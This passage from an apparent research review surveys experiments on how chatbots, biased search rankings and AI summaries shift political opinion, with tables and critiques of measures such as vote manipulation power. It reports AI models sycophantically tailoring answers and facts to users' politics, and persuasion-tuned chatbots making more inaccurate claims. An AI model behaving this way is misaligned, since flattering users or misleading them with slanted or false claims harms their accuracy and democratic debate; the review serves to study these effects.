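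Those users made different arguments, perhaps of different quality. So the researchers also ran nearly 150,000 conversations with simulated users, some of whom defended the same position for different reasons. For example, a left-wing opponent of a tax increase might object to the burden on workers, and a right-wing one to state overreach. The models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument than the right-wing user's. They also accepted experts' arguments more often than those of users who seemed less knowledgeable (51% against 41%).

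If the most popular chatbots behave the same way, which the study didn't test, they will tend to agree with left-leaning users and push back on right-leaning ones. Average opinion would then move left and the spread of opinion would shrink, unless right-leaning users gave the answers less weight. The asymmetry can change with training data. After further training on Wikipedia articles, the smaller Qwen model favored left-wing over right-wing users by 13.1 points. After training on articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, the gap was −1.2 points.

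### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that people held more extreme political views, and were more certain of them, after brief conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The change in attitudes came mainly from the one-sided facts that the agreeable chatbot presented, while its validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. The researchers had set the chatbots up to agree or disagree, so the experiments don't measure how often chatbots agree with users by default.

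Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint published in *Science* in 2026. The preprint describes two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read a scenario and an AI's response to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned participants an AI that affirmed the user's actions or one that didn't, and checked that the affirming chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. People who got affirmation were more convinced that they were in the right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more willing to use the AI again.

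These results make it more plausible that a chatbot's agreement hardens users' political views, but political disputes differ from personal quarrels. A chatbot can check a claim about taxes against other evidence, whereas it has only the user's account of a quarrel with a friend. Voters also hear from campaigns and from people who disagree with them.

Sycophancy can make people's beliefs less accurate even when they recognize it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents a theoretical model in which an AI has more information than the user, and its objective includes both accuracy and the user's feelings. Users who expect flattery can correct for its political slant, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who don't expect it mistake the flattery for information. If a chatbot tells an opponent of Proposition 40 that the revenue will disappoint,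 that person can't easily tell whether the outlook is really poor or the chatbot is just being agreeable.

### How much of an answer adapts

Timoneda measured how much chatbots' answers depend on the user. In July 2026, scripted users revealed their views to six models over seven messages, then asked a direct question and pressed twice for an answer. The 7,500 conversations covered five topics. All six models adapted their opinion of pineapple on pizza to the user's taste, but all condemned Nazism, even to a sympathizer. On climate change, four of the six gave skeptics and non-skeptics virtually the same answer. Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position in about half its answers to skeptics. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok 4.3 scored 9.6 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves and 6.8 with strong skeptics.

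The models differed most on abortion. GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 4.8 with strongly conservative users and 8.4 with strongly liberal ones. Gemma never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined about three-quarters of the direct questions, but its replies to the user's earlier messages had already leaned towards the user's side. Timoneda accessed the models through programming interfaces or ran them locally, so the consumer apps, which have their own instructions and memory, may behave differently.

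GPT-5.5's answers on abortion shift toward the user's views, but they could still narrow the range of opinion. Suppose the strongly conservative user's own view is 0 and the strongly liberal user's is 10. The answers they get are only 3.6 points apart, so giving those answers any weight brings the two users closer together. If answers adapted to that degree across a whole population, and everyone gave them a weight of 0.2, the variance formula implies that the standard deviation of opinion would fall from 2 to about 1.74. It would fall to 1.6 if everyone got the same answer, and stay at 2 if everyone got their own view back. Answers would therefore have to match each user's view completely to prevent the narrowing. Opinions would spread further apart only if answers were more extreme than the user's view, or if agreement made people more extreme, as it did in the experiments by Rathje and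 colleagues.

The effect also depends on which part of the answer the chatbot adapts to the user. If it changes only the tone, two people who disagree read the same substance in friendlier words and may be more willing to accept it. If it changes the emphasis, they come away with different reasons, which preserves the diversity of opinion but leaves them with less in common to discuss. If it gives them conflicting facts, at least one of them is misinformed.

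So far, the models have readily adapted their wording and recommendations to the user, but have changed well-established facts much less. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that models adjust the facts they present when a question leaves room for hedging. Proposition 40 left plenty of room, because one estimate put its revenue at $100 billion and another at $40 billion. A chatbot could quote the first to a supporter and the second to an opponent without saying anything false to either.

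## What did experiments with biased search results show?

People worried about search engines' influence before they worried about chatbots. A search for Proposition 40 might bring up pages with very different revenue estimates, but many people will read only the first one. If a single company handles most of a country's searches, whoever sets its ranking could sway undecided voters toward one side, and the other side couldn't respond as it can to a television ad.

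### The search engine manipulation effect

The psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this idea in *The search engine manipulation effect*, a 2015 paper that Epstein (2023) later included in testimony to the US Senate. They built a mock search engine called Kadoodle and used it in five experiments with 4,556 people. In four of them, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election, whom most participants hardly knew.

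Participants read short biographies of the candidates, said how they would vote, searched for up to 15 minutes and then said again how they would vote. Everyone had access to the same 30 real web pages, listed six to a results page, and only the order differed. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the pages favoring Gillard first, the pages favoring Abbott first, or a ranking that favored neither. In every experiment after the first, they disguised the bias by moving one result that favored the other candidate onto the first page.

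The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 national election, with 2,150 undecided people who had not yet voted. The rankings favored Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no neutral group.

| Experiment | Chose the candidate their ranking favored, before → after | Vote manipulation power | Rise in percentage points | Noticed the bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
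| San Diego, no disguise | 31 → 46 of 68 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 25% |
| San Diego, opponent's page in fourth place | 30 → 49 of 68 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 15% |
| San Diego, opponent's page in third place | 30 → 41 of 68 | 36.7% | 16.2 | 0% |
| United States, online | 701 → 961 of 1,400 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 8.6% |
| India | 728 → 805 of 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 0.5% |

"Vote manipulation power" (VMP) is Epstein and Robertson's main measure. It is the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the candidate their ranking favored:

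**VMP = (x′ − x) / x**

Here *x* is the number who chose that candidate before searching, and *x*′ is the number afterwards. Suppose 200 undecided Californians research Proposition 40, half of them with a ranking that favors the tax and half with one that opposes it. In each group, 50 people agree with their ranking before searching and 60 agree afterwards. The VMP is (120 − 100) / 100, or 20%, but the increase is 20 people out of 200, or 10 percentage points. The VMP is larger because it divides by the number of people who already agreed instead of by everyone. If only 20 people in each group had agreed at first, the same ten converts per group would give a VMP of 50%.

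In *Watching the watchers*, a critique published by AlgorithmWatch, Zweig points out that VMP can exceed 100% when there are three candidates. Zweig also objects that VMP adds up the gains from opposite rankings, although a real search engine could favor only one side at a time. In India, the favored candidate gained 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on which candidate it was.

VMP is still useful for estimating what winning margin a biased ranking could overturn in a two-way race that starts even. In such a race, VMP equals the change in the margin, because each person who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Epstein and Robertson multiply it by the share of voters who are online and the share of those who are undecided. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of them are undecided and the VMP is 25%, a biased ranking could overturn a margin of 2%. However, a VMP of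 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of undecided voters changed their minds.

In the American online experiment, 54% of the control group, who saw a neutral ranking, chose Gillard, compared with 70% of people who saw the pro-Gillard ranking and 33% of those who saw the pro-Abbott one. That difference is large, given that all three groups could open the same pages.

The most quoted figures have weaker support. The paper's abstract puts the shift in undecided voters' preferences at "20% or more". Zweig traces this to the Indian experiment, where the VMP rose from 10.6% to 19.8% once the researchers excluded 56 people who had moved away from the favored candidate, an exclusion that was bound to raise it. The often-repeated 80% figure comes from moderate Republicans in the American online experiment, one of many subgroups the researchers examined. Zweig compares picking out such a result to throwing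 dice until a lucky streak turns up.

The reported share of people who noticed the bias is probably too low as well. To avoid leading questions, the researchers asked only whether anything about the search had "bothered" participants, then looked for signs in their comments that they had recognized the bias. In a later experiment, people saw a banner stating that their ranking favored one candidate, yet researchers using the same method counted only 21.5% of them as aware of the bias.

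### Warnings, other topics and single answers

That later experiment tested warnings. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) asked 3,600 people, mostly Americans, to choose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates in Britain's 2015 election. The VMP was 39.0% without a warning and 22.1% with a warning banner. When a label beside each result also showed which candidate it favored, the VMP fell to 13.8% and people clicked further down the list. Only alternating between results that favored each candidate eliminated the effect, which is unsurprising because such a ranking has almost no bias.

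Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested issues instead of candidates. They asked 1,137 Americans whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The equivalents of vote manipulation power (VMP) were 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%, respectively. For artificial intelligence, the number of people who agreed with the view their search ranking favored rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, an increase of 12.6 percentage points.

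In Epstein and Li's experiments on artificial intelligence and fracking, the standard deviation of opinions on an 11-point scale rose in all six groups, even those where everyone saw the same one-sided ranking. It rose most, from 2.7 to 3.7, among people who saw alternating results about fracking. Epstein and Li admitted only people without strong beliefs on the topic, so many of them were probably forming a view for the first time and moved away from the middle as they did so. The simple model of opinion would predict that the spread narrows, but only because it assumes that people average what they read with a view they already hold.

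The suggestions a search engine shows as people type can influence them before they see any results. Negative words attract more clicks than neutral or positive ones, so removing negative suggestions for only one candidate would steer people towards worse news about the other. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes this research and adds three experiments on single answers, with 1,736 Americans and the same two Australian candidates. Answer boxes above the search results shifted voting preferences by up to 38.6%. A single spoken answer from a simulated Alexa shifted them by more than 40%, and several answers with the same slant shifted them by more than 65%.

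Epstein's group reports most of its results as VMP, so the changes in percentage points were probably much smaller. The answer boxes were also crude. One stated that "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", whereas ChatGPT, for instance, would not tell the West Virginia voter whom to choose.

### Would it work in a real election?

The American participants had little reason to resist, since they knew almost nothing about the candidates and had no stake in the result. VMP was 19.3% among those who said they were fairly familiar with the candidates, half that of the others. Epstein and Robertson ran the Indian experiment to address this weakness. Participants there rated their familiarity with each candidate at about 8 out of 10. The ranking still had an effect, but the increase was 3.6 percentage points instead of 18.6. The studies reviewed in *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) also found that biased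 results and featured snippets can shift attitudes, but that people with strong views engage less with opposing viewpoints and rarely change their minds.

Participants also gave their second vote right after a single search, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might fade within hours. They argue that real voters would see biased rankings repeatedly for weeks, which could make the shift stronger and more stable. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* supports part of this argument, because shifts grew with repeated exposure to content with the same bias. But that growth doesn't show how much of the shift would remain on polling day, and laboratory effects are often smaller in daily life.

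Participants also saw no competing message during the experiments. Candidates who can't change a search engine's ranking can still reach the same voters elsewhere, as the well-funded campaign against Proposition 40 did. Epstein and Robertson argue, however, that candidates have no way to compensate for a ranking that a dominant search engine controls. The experiment in India partly tested this, because the voters had been through weeks of campaigning, but they voted before any campaign could respond to what they had just read.

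All the experiments focused on people who were undecided. Epstein and Robertson justify this by arguing that undecided voters determine the outcome of close elections. But the effect on public opinion as a whole is smaller. If a tenth of the electorate is undecided and the ranking moves that group by 3.6 points, the whole electorate moves by about a third of a point.

### What real search engines show people

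None of these experiments is evidence that a company has biased its results to sway an election. Epstein has nevertheless claimed in ProMarket that Google has "likely been determining the outcomes" of more than 25% of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper estimated that nearly 25% of national elections are won by margins under 3%. But Google could have decided one of these elections only if its results favored the winner by enough to change the outcome. Epstein has also estimated that technology platforms acting together could shift 15 million votes to Joe Biden in 2020. Reason reports that such numbers come from combining results from several studies.

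A ranking can favor one side without anyone intending it. Search engines rank pages partly by popularity, so a popular candidate's pages may rise and win the candidate more support. Epstein and Robertson call this a "digital bandwagon effect". Similarly, the paper on answer boxes cites a 2019 study that found a liberal bias in Google's news boxes, and suggests that there may simply be more left-leaning stories.

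Robertson later led an audit of what Google shows real users. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved their search results during the 2018 and 2020 American elections. Robertson and colleagues published the final version in *Nature* in 2023, under a new title. The researchers scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to +1 (only Republicans did) and compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats:

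| Average gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News sites in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they opened from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed both groups much the same sources, but the groups then chose different ones. Differences in age, other demographics and search terms explained much of the small gap between the groups' search results. Unreliable news sites were rare, appearing on 2% of the average participant's result pages in 2018 and 0.7% in 2020.

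This is good evidence against the idea that Google traps partisans in separate "filter bubbles". It isn't evidence that the ranking is neutral, because results that leaned the same way for everyone would also produce a small gap. The scores also describe whole news sites, so they can't be used to tell whether a particular page favors a candidate. Quartz reports that the researchers said the findings don't fully vindicate Google.

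Data on news sites' audiences are consistent with *Nature*'s audit, which followed individual people. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) measured the variance in visitors' politics on a scale from 0 to 10. The variance averaged 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits, so search brought sites a more politically mixed audience on average.

### From a list of links to one answer

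Partisans diverged when choosing among links, a step that a chatbot's composed answer largely removes. Someone using a search engine can still scroll down to the twentieth result, but an argument that a chatbot leaves out doesn't appear on the screen at all. But a chatbot can present both sides in one paragraph, and users can ask for whatever seems to be missing. Chatbots also seem to teach people about as much about politics as searching does, according to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025).

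Search pages with AI summaries combine search results with chatbot-style text. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order: four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Some participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

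Compared with no summary, the benefit summary made attitudes 0.25 SD more favorable and the harm summary made them 0.27 SD less favorable. The summaries contained nothing that wasn't already on the page, so the experiment came close to testing framing alone. Placing a summary at the top instead of in the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, but position mattered less than whether there was a summary at all. Only the harm summary clearly changed people's support for regulation or what they intended to do themselves. Participants couldn't click on any of the results, which may have made the summary more influential than it would be in a real search.

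*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) reported an experiment in which an AI search system gave participants information either for or against ranked-choice voting, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. In ranked-choice voting, voters list candidates in order of preference. A Syracuse University test page that appears to belong to the experiment has instructions to chat with a "Policy Assistant" for three to five exchanges, while the system retrieves documents from a collection of supportive or critical sources.

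The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that one-sided facts did more than validation to make people's views more extreme. In the ranked-choice voting experiment, however, only the assistant's tone was sycophantic. It could flatter a supporter of ranked-choice voting while arguing against it, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a chatbot adopts the user's opinion.

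The evidence on trust is mixed. People who trusted AI more were less susceptible to the biased information about ranked-choice voting, but Xu and colleagues found that trust strengthened several of the summaries' effects. One possible reason is that the voting experiment separately measured a "machine heuristic", usually understood as a belief that machines are more objective than people, and this belief made participants more susceptible.

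The experiments' results were more consistent on familiarity. People who had already encountered ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the slant and the flattery, and American participants who knew more about Gillard and Abbott were less affected by the ranking. So a slanted chatbot would probably have had less influence on opinions about Proposition 40, which voters heard about constantly, than on opinions about the more obscure of the other 13 propositions on the same ballot.

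## How far can a chatbot move opinion when told to persuade?

A chatbot can write its own case for Proposition 40 and answer a voter's objections one at a time, whereas a biased search ranking only reorders pages that other people wrote. Researchers have measured the effect of such persuasion by telling chatbots to take a side and recording how far people's views moved. Most of these experiments test overt persuasion, in which the chatbot openly argues for a position in a conversation about it, rather than stealth persuasion, in which it slips arguments into conversations about something else.

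### The largest experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 LLMs, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the LLM to argue for one position from a politically balanced set of 707. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

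Relative to the control group, the conversations moved people towards the assigned position by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at first. These are points on the agreement scale, not the share of people who changed sides, though the paper calls them percentage points. Someone who goes from 20 to 35 has moved 15 points and still disagrees. In the simple model, an opponent who starts at 30 and moves 15 of the 70 points to full agreement has given the chatbot a weight of 15/70, or about 0.2.

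A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved participants' opinions 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for a 200-word text it wrote. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that neither conversation nor tailored messages clearly beat a single generic message, but their study was smaller, and a small study can easily miss a difference of three or four points. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

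### What made the chatbots more persuasive

The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to see which mattered most:

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
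| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The instruction to use facts made the chatbots 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction did. Persuasion training added as much as 51%. The effective method used a reward model to predict which of several possible replies would change the person's mind most. Training models to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing. With the reward model, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's permission or its largest model.

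Ordinary updates can also change how persuasive a chatbot is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions 11.8 points and the August 2024 version 8.6, although the two were about the same size. The researchers would expect roughly the same gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Using personal information made chatbots surprisingly little more persuasive, given the alarm about "microtargeting" after the 2016 elections. The researchers tried three ways of using people's attitudes and, in some cases, their demographics, and none added more than a point. This suggests that different people respond to the same argument in much the same way. If so, a persuader has little reason to vary the message, and a large audience could hear the same few claims.

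The best predictor of a chatbot's persuasiveness was information density, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions and 75% among commercial models. Telling the chatbot to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive.

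This doesn't prove that the claims themselves change people's minds, because a chatbot that makes more claims may also sound more confident or more expert. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on voters, in which a chatbot became far less persuasive when researchers barred it from using facts. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the ban may have made the chatbot's replies worse in other ways too.

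### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg's team also used an LLM with web access to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the chatbots' claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate. On a subset, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 82% to 72% in the third experiment. David Rand, a senior author, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a chatbot that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones.

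False claims seem to be a by-product of this pressure and don't seem to explain why it works. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive. A model with more knowledge might therefore persuade as well with fewer errors. Among models with identical later training, the larger ones were more accurate. The commercial models didn't follow this pattern, and GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older.

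Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. It would move people 15.9 points on average, and initial opponents 26.1 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. A voter would therefore hear nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also about 16 accurate ones instead of about five.

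How this affects the voter's overall accuracy depends on which claims they remember and what the chatbot left out. Rand told Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, that "arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

### Three elections and a ballot measure

Voters may be harder to move on a presidential candidate than on one of the 707 issues in the *Science* paper, many of which they have seldom thought about. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. In the first experiment, 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024 (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The researchers then randomly assigned them a chatbot that advocated for one of the two. Participants knew it would try to persuade them.

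Waldron reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and that a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more favorable. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary for *Nature*, that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

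Few participants changed how they planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, the political scientist who tested generic and tailored messages, told Science News that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but "doesn't change your view of your own candidate."

The effects were larger elsewhere. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The shift also reached double digits in an experiment on Massachusetts's vote on legalizing psychedelic drugs, but that estimate is less precise because the experiment had only about 500 participants, according to Scientific American. The effects may have differed because people resist persuasion more when they already know a lot about the subject. Americans had heard about Trump for nearly a decade,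 while probably few people in Massachusetts had a settled opinion on psychedelics. Familiarity also weakened the effects of biased search rankings and slanted information about ranked-choice voting.

In all three countries, chatbots that supported the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those that supported the left-leaning one, although the researchers had told both to stick to facts. Politically balanced groups of laypeople confirmed the difference. Vargiu and Nai suggest that it reflects an imbalance in what the models "know". Waldron reports a similar pattern on social media, where users on the right share more inaccurate information than users on the left. If the models learned from such material, they may have had weaker evidence for the right-leaning candidates, but the experiment can't confirm that.

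This asymmetry matters even if the two sides' chatbots are equally persuasive. Their effects on average opinion could cancel out, but voters on both sides could still pick up false beliefs, mostly from the right-leaning candidate's chatbot.

### Newer models and campaign ads

Waldron puts the pro-Harris chatbot's effect at about four times that of ads from the 2016 and 2020 elections. But that comparison combines experiments with different participants and methods. Chen, Kalla and Le made a more direct comparison in August 2025 by randomly assigning Americans to watch a 30- to 60-second political video, talk with a chatbot, or do neither.

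On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, the video raised the share of people in favor by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour, the chatbots argued against the increase and raised opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault kept the video against the increase from playing, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points, using an earlier experiment and adjusting for differences between the samples. The chatbots were therefore about 1.5 times as persuasive as the video on tuition and about 2.3 times as persuasive on the minimum wage.

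The chatbots also had more time to argue. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words, far more than fit into a minute of video, and the participant wrote 68. The comparison is fair for a campaign that wants to know how persuasive each format can be, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's arguments are better.

According to Vargiu and Nai, political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, yet the short video in this experiment moved 13.5% of people into the supporting group. Policy opinions are easier to change than votes, participants had little to distract them, and the researchers asked for their opinions immediately afterwards. Those conditions probably inflate the chatbots' results too.

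In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 6,157 people, instructing the chatbot to argue against each participant's view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of participants, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The margins of error overlap considerably, but the order was the same on both issues. The models nearly always did as the researchers asked, though Claude refused once and discussed both sides instead. A chatbot that declines to take sides by default may therefore argue for one when a campaign, or a business that builds on the model, tells it to.

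All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position than for the conservative one. The researchers didn't assign the direction at random, so the difference may be because the conservatives in the sample were easier to persuade on these two issues.

The instruction to use facts had no overall advantage this time. It helped Claude and Grok but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. An LLM also rated the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. The use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved, while suggestions of concrete action were associated with larger shifts. Chatbots may suggest action mainly to people who are already changing their minds, so the shifts may have led to the suggestions. Still, GPT-5's results and the lack of a link between sources and numbers and opinion change suggest that information density worked for the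 models of early 2025 but may not make chatbots more persuasive in general.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed against people who had strong incentives to succeed and either proven persuasive skill or long professional experience. The AI systems were more persuasive, but the conversations were in text, which suits an LLM better than it suits a canvasser, who might do better in person.

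### From opinions to petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and electoral reform. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. Compared with people who discussed a neutral topic with an AI, those whom a chatbot tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

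Support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 SD in the second study. The chatbots that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. With so few data points, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. But of the eight strategies, telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue was the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

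An exploratory analysis suggests this is because opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas signatures came mostly from people who already had. A chatbot can therefore change which opinions politicians hear without changing what the public thinks. If it persuaded only opponents of Proposition 40 to write to their representatives, the tax would look less popular even though the average and spread of opinion hadn't changed.

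Signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers asked for signatures at the end of a paid survey, minutes after the conversation. They acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to engage like this in other settings.

### Who would start the conversation?

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence of what a conversation does once it takes place, but they don't show who would choose to have one. A Harris voter in the *Nature* experiment talked with a pro-Trump chatbot because the researchers had assigned it, and few Harris voters would seek one out at home. Campaigns can buy attention for ads, and they spent $1.9 billion on online advertising in the 2024 election cycle, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), but it is harder to get someone to talk willingly with a chatbot for nine minutes.

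Ben Tappin, who worked on both of Hackenburg's papers, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the number of people a message reaches varies far more than its effect on each of them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but is rarely tens of times as persuasive. Suppose a chatbot raises support by 10 points among the 1% of voters who talk to it, while an ad raises support by half a point among the 60% who see it. The chatbot would raise average support across all voters by 0.1 points and the ad by 0.3.

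As in the search experiments, participants gave their opinion before the other side could reply. In a campaign, opponents could also attack the chatbot itself. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) finds that chatbots persuade less when people see them as politically biased. A field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), found much weaker effects than these conversations produced.

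### Why persuasion isn't homogenization

Even a very persuasive chatbot may not make opinions more alike. Lin and colleagues randomized which candidate the chatbot supported, partly so that the experiment wouldn't shift opinion overall. Individuals' opinions moved, but in opposite directions. This table uses the simple model to show how the effect on the spread of opinions depends on who hears which side. In every row, the chatbot argues for an extreme position on Proposition 40 (0 or 10), and users give that position a weight of 0.2. Their views start with an average of 5 and an SD of 2.

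| What the chatbot argues | New average | New SD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the tax, to everyone | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| For or against, at random | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Against each user's own side | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| For each user's own side | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in every row, yet the standard deviation of opinion can halve or rise by a quarter. In a persuasion experiment, researchers measure the weight and choose the other conditions themselves. The November experiment by Chen and colleagues corresponds to the third row, where views converge most, because every participant talked with a chatbot that argued for the opposing side.

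The American election results show the same dependence on a smaller scale. If every likely Trump voter talked with the pro-Harris chatbot and every likely Harris voter with the pro-Trump one, the gap between the two groups would shrink by about 5.4 points. If both groups talked with their own candidate's chatbot, the gap would grow slightly. The fourth row therefore probably exaggerates how far people would move apart, since supporters had little room left to move. But of the four rows, it is closest to what people would choose for themselves, because a campaign's chatbot would mostly attract that campaign's supporters.

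## Do chatbots shift opinion when users only want information or help?

Few people use a chatbot to hear one side of an argument. A voter is more likely to ask for a summary of Proposition 40, or for help with a letter to the local paper about it. The chatbot's text may still be slanted, even though nobody is trying to persuade the voter.

Some experiments on this kind of use test the slant of a chatbot's default answers, while others impose a slant through hidden instructions. Imposing a slant can show whether a slanted summary or suggestion changes minds at all, but only tests of default answers can provide evidence that chatbots already do this to the public.

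### Reading a summary

The clearest test of a chatbot's default lean comes from *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, based mainly at Yale, had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968. The protests were led by groups called the Third World Liberation Front, which demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of color.

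The researchers randomly assigned people to read summaries from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o. For the default version, they told GPT-4o only to write as a historian and teacher. For two other versions, they first used survey data to give it liberal or conservative opinions. All versions were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The Wikipedia group averaged 3.47.

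| GPT-4o's summary | All readers, compared with Wikipedia's | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | +0.10 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Liberal framing | +0.21 | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Conservative framing | −0.11 | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.17 |

The overall differences were 0.14, 0.28 and 0.13 standard deviations, so the default summary had about half the effect of one that GPT-4o was asked to write from a liberal viewpoint.

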